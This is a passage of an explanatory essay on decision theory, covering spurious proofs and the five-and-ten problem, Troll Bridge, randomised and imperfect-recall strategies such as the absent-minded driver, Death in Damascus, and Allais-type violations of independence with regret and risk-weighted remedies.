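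Suppose taking a five-dollar bill gives utility 5 and taking a ten gives utility 10. The agent may still take the five, for two logical reasons. First, an "if … then" statement in this system is true whenever its "if" part is false. Second, by Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

1. Suppose the system proves that the agent takes the five.
2. Then it proves that the agent does not take the ten.
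3. Then it proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", because the first part is false.
4. The agent finds this proof before any other about the ten, and it also proves that the five gives 5.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
6. So if the system proves that the agent takes the five, the agent does take it. The system can prove this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes the five.

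If the system proves only truths, the agent takes the five. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is then true as a statement of logic, but only because the agent acted on it by taking the five, so it is useless as a guide to what the agent would get by taking the ten.

Step 4 requires the agent to know the order in which it would find proofs. Without that knowledge the argument must fail, because otherwise a matching argument would prove that the agent takes the ten. Another program can also exploit the weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that obeys a proof from outside after checking that it is valid. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof that leads it to a bad action.

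The same logic can also make an untaken action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where Low pays 1, Medium 2 and High 3. Because the program never outputs Medium, one can prove the statement "If this program outputs Medium, it gets 3". A search that looks for the best outcome first may therefore recommend Medium. They ask whether such a program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it.

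Vladimir Nesov proposed a way out called *playing chicken with the universe*. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a sound system contains no such proof, and the argument above can't get past step 2. An agent can get the same protection by first checking, for every action, whether it can prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind.

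The rule's drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. The agent might also delete the rule if it could rewrite its own program. For an agent that uses probabilities, the natural counterpart is to take any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

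### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the chicken rule causes a problem. An agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying off it, and −10 if a troll blows it up. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent stays off the bridge unless it has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.

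1. Suppose the agent crosses, and the system proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Since the agent crosses, it must also have proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. The system has then proved incompatible things about an action the agent takes, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
5. So if the system proves that crossing gives −10, crossing gives −10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that crossing gives −10.

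The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, since a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Strangely, though, the agent is sure the bridge would explode if it crossed.

In the probabilistic version, the agent maximises conditional expected utility but crosses at once if it assigns crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent has credence r that it would be crossing for that reason, crossing should be worth 10 − 20r, which is positive for any r below one half. But an argument like the one above makes the agent certain that crossing would yield −10. The agent would still refuse to cross, and so forgo the 10, even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001.

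*Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion, and it resembles the cosmic-ray case even more closely. The agent would cross only because of a fault, so supposing that it crosses means supposing that there is a fault. One commenter finds the reasoning sane, at least for an agent that acts only on proof, because crossing would show that its logic had failed. Demski replies that a chess player shouldn't reject a strong move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and then bungle the rest of the game. The reply is convincing for the probabilistic agent, which has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

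Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. According to *Troll Bridge*, a learning agent that reasons about proofs might cross safely many times, then discover the argument against crossing and stop. A simple learner that never reasons about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. The post says the argument also works for agents that respect only the proofs they can find. That claim needs more care, because Löb's theorem in its usual form covers proofs of any length.

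Intervening on the action would hold r fixed and let the agent weigh the risk, but only if the modeller can separate the action from the reasoning that produces it. A proof-based agent with the chicken rule won't cross the bridge, and dropping the rule brings back the five-and-ten problem. Troll Bridge was originally devised as a counterexample to another proposal, which judges an untaken action by the length of the proofs about it. Demski also considers the possibility that the problem is too hard, and that any agent that reasons about its own logic will be open to arguments like this one.

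## Randomised strategies and agents that forget

An agent that explores sometimes acts at random, but in a single decision expected utility usually gives it no reason to. Let a mixture σ give each action a the probability σ(a). If the outcome depends only on the action the agent takes, and not on how likely she was to take it, then

P(o | σ) = Σ σ(a) × P(o | a)

Multiplying by the utilities and summing over outcomes gives

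EU(σ) = Σ σ(a) × EU(a)

The value of a mixture is therefore a weighted average of the values of its actions, and an average can't be higher than its largest term. If two actions are worth 60 and 100, tossing a fair coin between them is worth 80. A mixture is optimal only if every action it might produce is optimal, and then the agent could just as well take any of those actions for certain. So the formula can represent a randomised strategy, but no utilities over outcomes make it strictly better than every *pure* strategy (one without randomness). The doctor who gave each type its better option only 80% of the time cured 78% of her patients when she could have cured 90%.

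*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for whole policies. Only deterministic policies can be the unique optimum, unless something restricts which policies are available. For similar reasons, no Markov reward (a discounted sum of numbers for each state and action) can make a mixed policy the unique optimum.

One can check a recommendation to randomise between two actions by writing the expected utility as a function of p, the probability of taking one of them. If the graph is a straight line, randomising is no better than taking the better of the two actions for certain. The graph can bend or jump if someone responds to p itself, or if the agent uses the same p more than once.

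### A follower who responds to the odds

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) discusses a game in which a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T gives the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If she can commit to B and the follower knows it, he plays R and she gets 3. If she commits to a fair coin toss between T and B, L is worth 0.5 to him and R is worth 1, so he plays R again. She then averages 3.5, which is more than the 2.5 average of the two pure commitments.

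More generally, let p be the probability of T. The follower gets p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so he prefers R while p is below 2/3. The leader gets 3 + p below that point and 1 + p above it. If the follower breaks the tie in her favour, her best commitment is p = 2/3, which gives her 3⅔. Otherwise, she can get almost as much by choosing p slightly below 2/3.

Mishra and colleagues represent a commitment as an intervention on the node for the leader's decision rule. Intervening on her action instead would hold the follower's choice fixed, and T would then give her 1 more than B. The benefit of randomising also depends on what the follower knows. If he sees how the coin lands, he plays L after T and R after B, and she averages only 2.5. If she commits to B in secret, he still plays L and she gets 1. Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but their payoffs imply 1. Her commitment must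 also be binding, because once he has chosen R, she gets 4 from T and only 3 from B.

### Mixing over plans or at each step

An agent who acts several times can use a *mixed strategy*, picking a whole plan at random before she starts, or a *behavioural strategy*, randomising afresh at each choice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that a mixed strategy is a lottery over plans. If nobody responds to the probabilities she uses, such a strategy can't have a higher expected utility than the best plan, even if she forgets things along the way.

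Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for an agent with *perfect recall*, who at every choice remembers everything she knew and did earlier. For any mixed strategy, some behavioural strategy gives the same probability distribution over outcomes, whatever other people do, and vice versa.

Without perfect recall, randomising over plans in advance and randomising at each decision may each achieve something the other can't. Suppose an agent sets two switches but forgets how she set the first before she reaches the second. She can set both up or both down with equal probability by tossing one coin in advance to choose a plan. If she tosses a new coin at each switch, the positions match only half the time. The difference would matter if an opponent were trying to guess the positions.

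A behavioural strategy, which randomises afresh at each choice, can beat every pure plan when the agent is *absentminded*, meaning that she can't tell whether she has already faced the same choice. A pure plan makes her do the same thing each time, but fresh randomness lets her act differently. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce John Isbell's 1957 proof that only absentminded agents can gain in this way. Any other agent meets each choice at most once, so her expected utility is linear in the probabilities at that choice when the others are fixed. She can therefore replace each random choice with its best action, one at a time, without lowering her expected utility.

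Separate copies of a program can be in the same position as an absentminded agent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones and is meant to learn what users like. If the phones can't communicate, a pure strategy shows everyone the same content, so the system learns very little. The two copies who earned $20 by choosing different letters would also need randomness if nobody showed them their numbers, because under any pure strategy they would choose the same letter and earn nothing. If each independently chose A with probability p, they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the expected payoff is $10.

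### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver on a motorway has to take the second exit to get home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit.

| Result | Probability | Utility |
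|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Drives past both | p² | 1 |

The strategy is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The slope is 4 − 6p, so the maximum is at p = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. Always driving on is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0, so maximising expected utility does require a randomised strategy here.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three junctions, where leaving at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth 0. If the driver continues at each junction with probability p, the expected utility is 10p² − 9p³, which has a maximum of about 1.83 at p = 20/27. In general, forgetting makes expected utility a polynomial in the action probabilities, and maximising it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast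 on all large problems.

### The choice at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver may want to change his plan when he reaches a junction, even though he knew he would reach one and his preferences haven't changed. Suppose first that he can't randomise and has planned to drive on. At a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for driving on. But if he leaves whenever he reaches a junction, he must be at the first one, where leaving is worth 0.

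Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the plan p = 2/3, he always visits the first junction and visits the second two-thirds of the time, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he can now pick a new p for this junction and any later one. Its value is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, against 1.6 for his original plan. But a driver who uses p = 1/3 should have a credence of 0.75 that he is at the first junction, and p = 1/2 then looks better. Repeated revisions converge to p = 4/9, which had an expected payoff of only about 1.19 before he set off.

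Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction decides only what to do there and should treat his behaviour at the other as fixed. If he would drive on with probability 2/3 at the other junction, reaching the second one is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are then

- Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Drive on: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

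The tie means that he has no reason to abandon the plan. For any planned p, if the first junction has weight 1 and the second has weight p, the chance of reaching it, then driving on beats leaving by (4 − 3p) + p − 4p = 4 − 6p. This is the slope of the original curve, so the two actions tie exactly where that curve is flat. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this kind of test. But because the actions tie, a driver choosing single actions has no positive reason to randomise, and he gets one only by comparing whole policies.

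In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he does at an identical junction. The question is fair, but it doesn't support p = 4/9. That answer assumes that a change of mind affects later junctions but not earlier ones, even though the same reasoning would apply at both. The assumption would make more sense if someone had unexpectedly given him an autopilot, which could control the car only from then on.

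Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to reach the motorway first. This approach reproduces the best plan, but it also allows an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. That equilibrium has an expected payoff of 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he doesn't know which of the two agents he is.

### Which beliefs agree with the best plan?

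The driver's credence of 0.6 came from *thirding*, which weights each junction by how often he expects to visit it. *Halving* keeps the probability of each journey as it was before he set off and divides it equally among the junctions on that journey. With p = 2/3, this gives the first junction a credence of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. When she wakes, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 and halvers give it 1/2.

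Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that the best plan is always stable for a CDT agent who uses thirding and for an EDT agent who uses a version of halving. Here, a CDT agent supposes a change at the present junction only, while an EDT agent supposes the same change at every junction she can't distinguish from it. For the driver, the four combinations of CDT or EDT with thirding or halving give these stable probabilities of driving on.

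| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

An EDT agent who uses halving again maximises 4p − 3p². With thirding, he gives double weight to journeys that pass two junctions and also supposes that his choice applies at both, so he maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists this kind of double-counting and series of bets that guarantee a loss among the standard objections to the combination, but argues that they aren't decisive.

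Halving has a similar problem if the agent considers each choice alone. Suppose that every time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A halver who looks only at the present bet accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average. An EDT halver takes both bets into account and refuses.

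An example from the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that a stable plan need not be a good one. An agent chooses left, centre or right, possibly twice, without knowing whether it is her first choice, and may then choose X or Y. Left, then right, then X is worth 5; right, then Y is worth 1; every other sequence is worth 0. "Always centre, then X" is therefore worth 0, but it is stable for a CDT agent with thirding because no single change helps. An EDT agent with halving would reject that plan, but could still settle on "right, then Y", worth 1. The best plan is to toss a fair coin between left and right each time and then choose X, which is worth 5/4.

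*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies these ideas to predictors. Suppose a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, who can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she gives each possibility a credence of one half, one-boxing beats two-boxing by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, even under CDT.

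A predictor with 75% accuracy could simulate her half the time and otherwise toss a coin to decide whether to fill the box. Thirding then gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and the expected payoff of one-boxing is still about $332,667 higher than that of two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might reason this way even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her. This is harder to accept if the predictor only read her old letters, because then only she has her experiences.

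### Death in Damascus and ratifiability

In *Death in Damascus*, the agent forgets nothing, but Death foresees her decision, so each decision is evidence that the alternative would have been better. The table uses the same payoffs as before and shows how a CDT agent values each action once she has decided.

| Her decision | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, so Death is in Damascus | 0 | 999,000 |
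| Flee, so Death is in Aleppo | 1,000,000 | −1,000 |

Richard Jeffrey called an option *ratifiable* if it still has the highest expected utility supposing the agent has decided on it. A CDT agent checks this by updating her credences on the decision and then comparing the actions by intervention. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice, because it is $1,000 better whatever she has decided. In Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues say that versions of CDT that require ratifiability work badly for agents who can't randomise.

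Suppose the agent can randomise, staying in Damascus with probability r. Death knows r but can't predict the outcome, and goes to Damascus with the same probability r. If she decides on r = 0.5005, her credence that Death is in Damascus is also 0.5005, the only value at which staying and fleeing are worth the same, $499,500 each. By linearity, every mixture of the two is also worth $499,500, so her choice of r = 0.5005 is ratifiable. If she decided on a higher r she would prefer to flee, and if she decided on a lower r she would prefer to stay.

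This depends on Death being unable to foresee the result. If Death can foresee it, then once the randomiser selects staying, she expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks better by $999,000. If it selects fleeing, staying looks better. She dies in either case, and no mixture is stable.

The result also depends on how Death uses r. Suppose Death goes wherever she is more likely to be and tosses a fair coin if the two places are equally likely. If r is above one half, Death is certainly in Damascus and she would rather flee; if r is below one half, she would rather stay. At exactly one half, Death is equally likely to be in either place, so she would rather stay and save the $1,000 cost of fleeing. So no mixture is ratifiable, yet a fair coin toss is her best policy and is worth $499,500. Death's response to r jumps at one half, as the follower's did at two-thirds. Cooper and colleagues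 describe problems with jumps in which no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

Stability also requires the agent to value a mixture at the average of its parts' values. Suppose she instead scores a prospect halfway between its average and its worst outcome, and Death again matches her odds. At r = 0.5005, staying and fleeing still have the same average, but the worst outcome is 0 if she stays and −1,000 if she might flee. Staying scores 249,750 and every mixture scores 249,250, so she prefers to stay. At any other r, she would also want to change the odds, so no mixture is ratifiable for her, even with a randomiser that Death can't predict.

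Even for an agent who maximises expected utility, the ratifiable mixture is not quite the best policy. When Death matches her odds, a policy of staying with probability r is worth

1,000,000 × 2r(1 − r) − 1,000 × (1 − r)

This is highest at r = 0.50025, where it is 12.5 cents more than at the ratifiable 0.5005. The difference grows with the cost of fleeing. If fleeing cost $400,000, the ratifiable mixture would give staying a probability of 0.7 and be worth $300,000, while the best policy would give it a probability of 0.6 and be worth $320,000.

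## What the utilities are attached to and how they are combined

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss a coin in a single decision, because a mixture of actions is worth the average of their values. This result depends on attaching utilities to final outcomes, such as an amount of money, and averaging them using the probabilities as weights. Together these two modelling choices rule out some preferences that many people have and think reasonable.

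### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that is inconsistent with expected-utility maximisation. Kendiukhov's earlier post *On The Independence Axiom* uses the amounts below, shown here as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
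| B | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Let nothing have a utility of 0. Then

- A over B requires u(1m) > 0.89 × u(1m) + 0.10 × u(5m), so 0.11 × u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m)
- D over C requires 0.10 × u(5m) > 0.11 × u(1m)

No utilities for money satisfy both conditions.

These preferences violate the independence axiom. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between €1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of €5 million. Independence requires that the shared tickets not affect the preference, but for many people they do. When the shared tickets pay €1 million, A guarantees €1 million, while B risks leaving the agent with nothing. When they pay nothing, the agent will probably win nothing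 whichever option she picks.

A similar pattern appears with smaller sums. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both chances of winning by four reversed the preference, which also violates independence.

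### Tossing a coin for a car

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem, about fairness, in 1967. In a familiar version, a parent has one car to give and two equally deserving children, Ann and Ben. The parent is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather decide by tossing a fair coin than simply give it to either.

Suppose a parent would rather toss a coin to decide which of two children gets a car than give it to either child outright. If each outright gift has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The formula can represent the toss as a strategy, but no utilities for who gets the car make it better than both outright gifts. The parent prefers the toss because it gives each child a chance. This isn't an attitude to risk, since the parent doesn't mind which child wins.

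### Making regret and unfairness part of the outcome

John Broome responds that the tables describe the outcomes too coarsely. If winning nothing can reasonably bother someone more in one lottery than in another, the description of the outcome should include whatever makes it worse. Winning nothing under B could become "nothing, after turning down a certain million", with its own utility v. The Allais preferences then no longer conflict with expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

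Regret can explain the Allais preferences only if the utilities meet two conditions. With u(1m) = 1, the agent prefers D to C if u(5m) is above 1.1, and A to B if v is below 11 − 10 × u(5m). If €5 million has a utility of 1.2, v must be below −1, so the regret must be worse than €1 million is good. Someone who values €5 million twice as much as €1 million would need v to be below −9, which means regret more than nine times as bad as €1 million is good.

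The same method works for the parent. "Ann gets the car after a fair toss" might have a utility of 1.2 and "Ann gets the car outright" a utility of 1, and likewise for Ben. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of 1.2.

Redescribing outcomes can require preferences over impossible lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery that the modeller can build from the outcomes, including one that gives "Ann gets the car after a fair toss" with probability 1. But if Ann was certain to win, the toss wasn't fair. Savage's theory likewise needs an act that produces this outcome in every state.

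### When redescription explains too much

The more serious worry is that a modeller can use redescription to excuse any pattern of choice. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, which violates transitivity. Thoma shows how to remove the violation by splitting a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". The person now has a transitive ranking of four outcomes. When outcomes are described this finely, none occurs twice, so no choices could reveal a violation. The claim that the person maximises expected utility is then compatible with every pattern of choice, so a modeller can't use it to predict or criticise what the person does.

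Kendiukhov argues that defenders of independence move between two versions of the axiom. In one, outcomes can include moods, missed chances and the method of choosing, so no behaviour could violate the axiom. In the other, outcomes are things such as money or years of life, and the Allais choices violate it. In a comment on the post, Elliott Thornley replies that someone who would feel extra disappointment at getting nothing under B faces a different outcome, so the preferences are consistent with independence. Thornley seems right about people who would feel this way, but that defence needs evidence about their feelings beyond the choices themselves.

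Another commenter suggests a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never finds out how much it received. Disappointment then cannot affect the choice, so if someone still chooses A and D, there must be another explanation. One reader reported that they would still choose A and D, but the sure thing might also be attractive if the charity badly needs its first million.

Philosophers have proposed several limits on how finely a modeller may divide outcomes. Thoma describes these:

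| Proposal | When two outcomes count as different |
|---|---|
| Broome | It would not be irrational to prefer one to the other |
| Philip Pettit | They differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring is more than a preference between outcomes |
| James Dreier | In some circumstances, the agent actually prefers one to the other |

Joyce's rule for describing outcomes is equivalent to Dreier's. Broome also offers a version that keeps the descriptions fine-grained but adds *rational requirements of indifference*. A modeller may then distinguish "a when the alternative is b" from "a when the alternative is c", but an agent who has no good reason to prefer one to the other must be indifferent between them, so the preferences again form a cycle.

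Dreier's limit lets the description of an outcome include almost anything a person's preferences respond to, even silly things. Pettit's requires independent evidence that the Allais chooser cares about regret. Broome's requires that caring about regret be reasonable, which gives the axioms the most force but makes them depend on a prior judgement about what is worth caring about. Anyone who invokes regret or fairness to defend expected utility should say which limit they accept, and then describe outcomes the same way in every other problem.

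### Valuing what would have happened

Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson proposed a more systematic remedy in 2017, extending Jeffrey's theory so that the value of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise. Their agent also assigns desirabilities to counterfactual propositions, such as "I would have won a million if I had chosen A". Winning nothing can then be worse when this proposition is true than when it is false. In 2019 they added propositions about objective chances, so that an extra 1% chance of getting nothing can matter more to someone who had no such chance before.

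Koch and colleagues do something similar with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. An ordinary utility depends on the action and its actual outcome. A *counterfactual utility* depends on the action and the outcomes that every available action would have had. For two actions, the agent chooses the d that maximises

Σ P(y₀, y₁) × u(d; y₀, y₁)

where y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes of the two actions and the sum runs over all pairs. Koch and colleagues apply the four axioms to distributions over these richer descriptions, and the usual theorem follows. One further axiom brings back ordinary utilities. It says that the agent is indifferent between two prospects that involve the same action and the same distribution of actual outcomes, whatever the other actions would have produced.

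To model the $3,000 and $4,000 choices, they use a regret formula from the economist David Bell. If r is the amount by which the agent's lottery beat the other one, her utility is her winnings plus 1 − e^(−λr). The extra term is positive but never above 1 when she did better, and falls very steeply when she did worse. With λ = 0.003 and independent lotteries, the expected utilities are:

| Choice | Option | Expected utility |
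|---|---|---|
| First | 80% chance of $4,000 | 1,580 |
| First | $3,000 for certain | 2,985 |
| Second | 20% chance of $4,000 | −820 |
| Second | 25% chance of $3,000 | −23,664 |

This reproduces what most people chose without violating independence. The second choice no longer mixes both options of the first with the same third component, because that component now includes a record of which lottery the agent picked.

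But the regret in this example is extreme. Getting nothing when the other lottery paid $4,000 is as bad for the agent as losing about $163,000. She would also pay $820 to avoid hearing about the second pair of lotteries, even though neither can lose her money. The pattern persists for λ as low as about 0.0023, where missing $4,000 is still as bad as losing roughly $10,000.

Regret can also make preferences between ordinary lotteries go round in a circle. In another example from Koch and colleagues, each lottery gives three equally likely prizes:

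- a pays 2, 4 or 9
- b pays 1, 6 or 8
- c pays 3, 5 or 7

All three lotteries average 5. An agent who only wants to beat the lottery she turned down prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, because in each pair the preferred lottery wins with probability 5/9. The richer descriptions remove the circle by treating "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" as different things. Distinguishing options in this way is also what made transitivity empty, but here the modeller may add only the actions and their potential outcomes, not any label that happens to help. Koch and colleagues also show that ruling out circles among the lotteries themselves, however their results are correlated, requires the utility to be an ordinary one plus a term that is the same whichever lottery the agent picks and so can't affect her choice.

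Counterfactual utilities can express more than regret. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die by withholding it. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object that such an asymmetry can be absurd. In their example, someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, which have a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of killing the player. Surviving when the other gun would have killed has a utility of 1 for the more dangerous gun but only 1/2 for the safer one. If the guns' results are independent, the dangerous gun has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 0.119 and the safer one 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 0.071, so maximising expected utility means choosing the dangerous gun.

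Koch and colleagues respond by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can release an arrested person, who then has a 1/6 chance of rearrest, or demand cash bail, which lowers the chance to 1/7. Bail prevents some rearrests and causes others, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the court causes. The answer is fair, but it justifies only the form of the utility, since satisfying the axioms doesn't make these numbers sensible for a decision about a gun.

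Nobody can observe both what happens to a person on bail and what would have happened to that person after release, so data rarely determine how often the two outcomes occur together. Data always determine the expected utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome. With two actions, such a sum ranks policies exactly as some ordinary utility would.

### Weighting chances by risk

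Lara Buchak leaves the outcomes alone and changes how the agent combines them. Her agent has a *risk function* r, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight between 0 and 1. To score a prospect, the agent

1. lists the utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ;
2. starts with the worst, which she is sure to get at least;
3. for each step up, adds the size of the step multiplied by r(the probability of getting at least that much).

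As a formula,

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uᵢ)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where the sum starts from the second-worst outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent discounts improvements she isn't sure of getting. The agent in earlier examples who scored a prospect halfway between its average and its worst outcome was using a rule of the same form, with r(p) = p/2 for every p below 1.

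Let the utilities of €0, €1 million and €5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². The Allais options then score as follows.

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent chooses A and D, and nothing in the outcomes refers to regret.

The same risk function doesn't fit Kahneman and Tversky's choices. Squaring gives weights of 0.64 and 1 in the first pair, and 0.04 and 0.0625 in the second. The ratio is 0.64 in both pairs, so no utilities can make the preference reverse. The function r(p) = (p + p²)/2 does fit, even if utility equals dollars. In the first pair, the gamble scores 2,880 and the sure thing 3,000. In the second, the 20% chance scores 480 and the 25% chance 468.75. A modeller who calls an agent "risk-weighted" has therefore said little until she gives the function.

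A risk function does not help the parent either. Ann's getting the car and Ben's getting it have the same utility, so there is no gain in utility for the function to weight, and the toss again scores 1. Buchak's agents can even dislike randomising between options they rank equally. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of 4 is worth the same as 1 for certain. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 0, which scores only 0.75. Bottomley and Williamson's *weighted linear utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a recent rival, avoids this by requiring indifference between two equally good options and any lottery over them, but that rules out the parent's preference. Diamond's case therefore seems to need a change in what the utilities attach to, whereas the Allais choices can be handled either that way or by changing how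 the utilities are combined.

### Consistency across decision trees

Changing the rule of combination causes trouble when the agent learns something before she chooses. Suppose she first learns whether the ticket is between 12 and 100, and chooses only if it isn't. She then has the same choice in both Allais problems, between €1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of €5 million. With r(p) = p², the sure million scores 1 and the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she gambles. But she preferred A in the first problem before learning anything, which amounts to a plan to take the sure million.

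A trader can exploit this reversal:

1. The agent starts with B.
2. Before the draw, she pays a small fee to exchange B for A.
3. If the ticket turns out to be between 1 and 11, she pays another fee to exchange the sure million for the gamble.

Whichever ticket comes up, she now has what B would have given her, minus one or two fees. She would also rather not be told about the ticket before she chooses, even though the information is free. If she chooses before hearing about it, she gets A, worth 1, but if she chooses afterwards, she ends up with B's prospect, worth 0.9901.

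Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that such conflicts are unavoidable for agents who violate independence. In Kendiukhov's summary, independence follows from two conditions:

- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent carries out the plans she makes.
- *Consequentialism*: her choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there.

Consequentialism here is a condition on choices over time, not the ethical theory. The Allais chooser cannot meet both conditions, because the same decision comes up in both problems and she plans to choose differently in each.

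In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales discusses an argument that sophisticated AI systems would probably maximise expected utility. Its first premise is that someone could offer any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Its second is that sophisticated AI systems would probably not be exploitable in this way.

Kendiukhov thinks the argument overlooks the possibility of giving up consequentialism. A resolute agent, of the kind Edward McClennen described in 1990, exchanges B for A and then refuses the second trade because it isn't part of her plan. Resoluteness protects any agent whose scoring rule always favours a plan that does better in every state, as long as "refuse every trade" is one of her plans. Her chosen plan can't do worse in every state than refusing would, because refusing would then have scored higher.

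A sophisticated agent, who plans around her later choices, can be money-pumped in the usual sense of paying for something she could have kept for free. Kendiukhov first wrote that she was safe too, but corrected this after Thornley objected. Suppose she already has A, with a free option to switch to the gamble later. She foresees that she will switch, so she would pay to have the option removed, even though she could keep A for free by not switching.

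Thornley, drawing on Johan Gustafsson, also objects to resoluteness. When the resolute agent has to act, she either goes against what she now prefers, which looks irrational, or has changed her preferences, which does nothing to defend the original ones. Kendiukhov replies that her preferences were always about the whole tree and never changed. Whether this reply works depends on whether someone who knows the ticket isn't between 12 and 100 may still care what those tickets would have paid. People disagree about counterfactual mugging over the same question, and a defender of resoluteness who thinks the agent may still care has little reason to object to paying in that case.

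### How large must the reward be?

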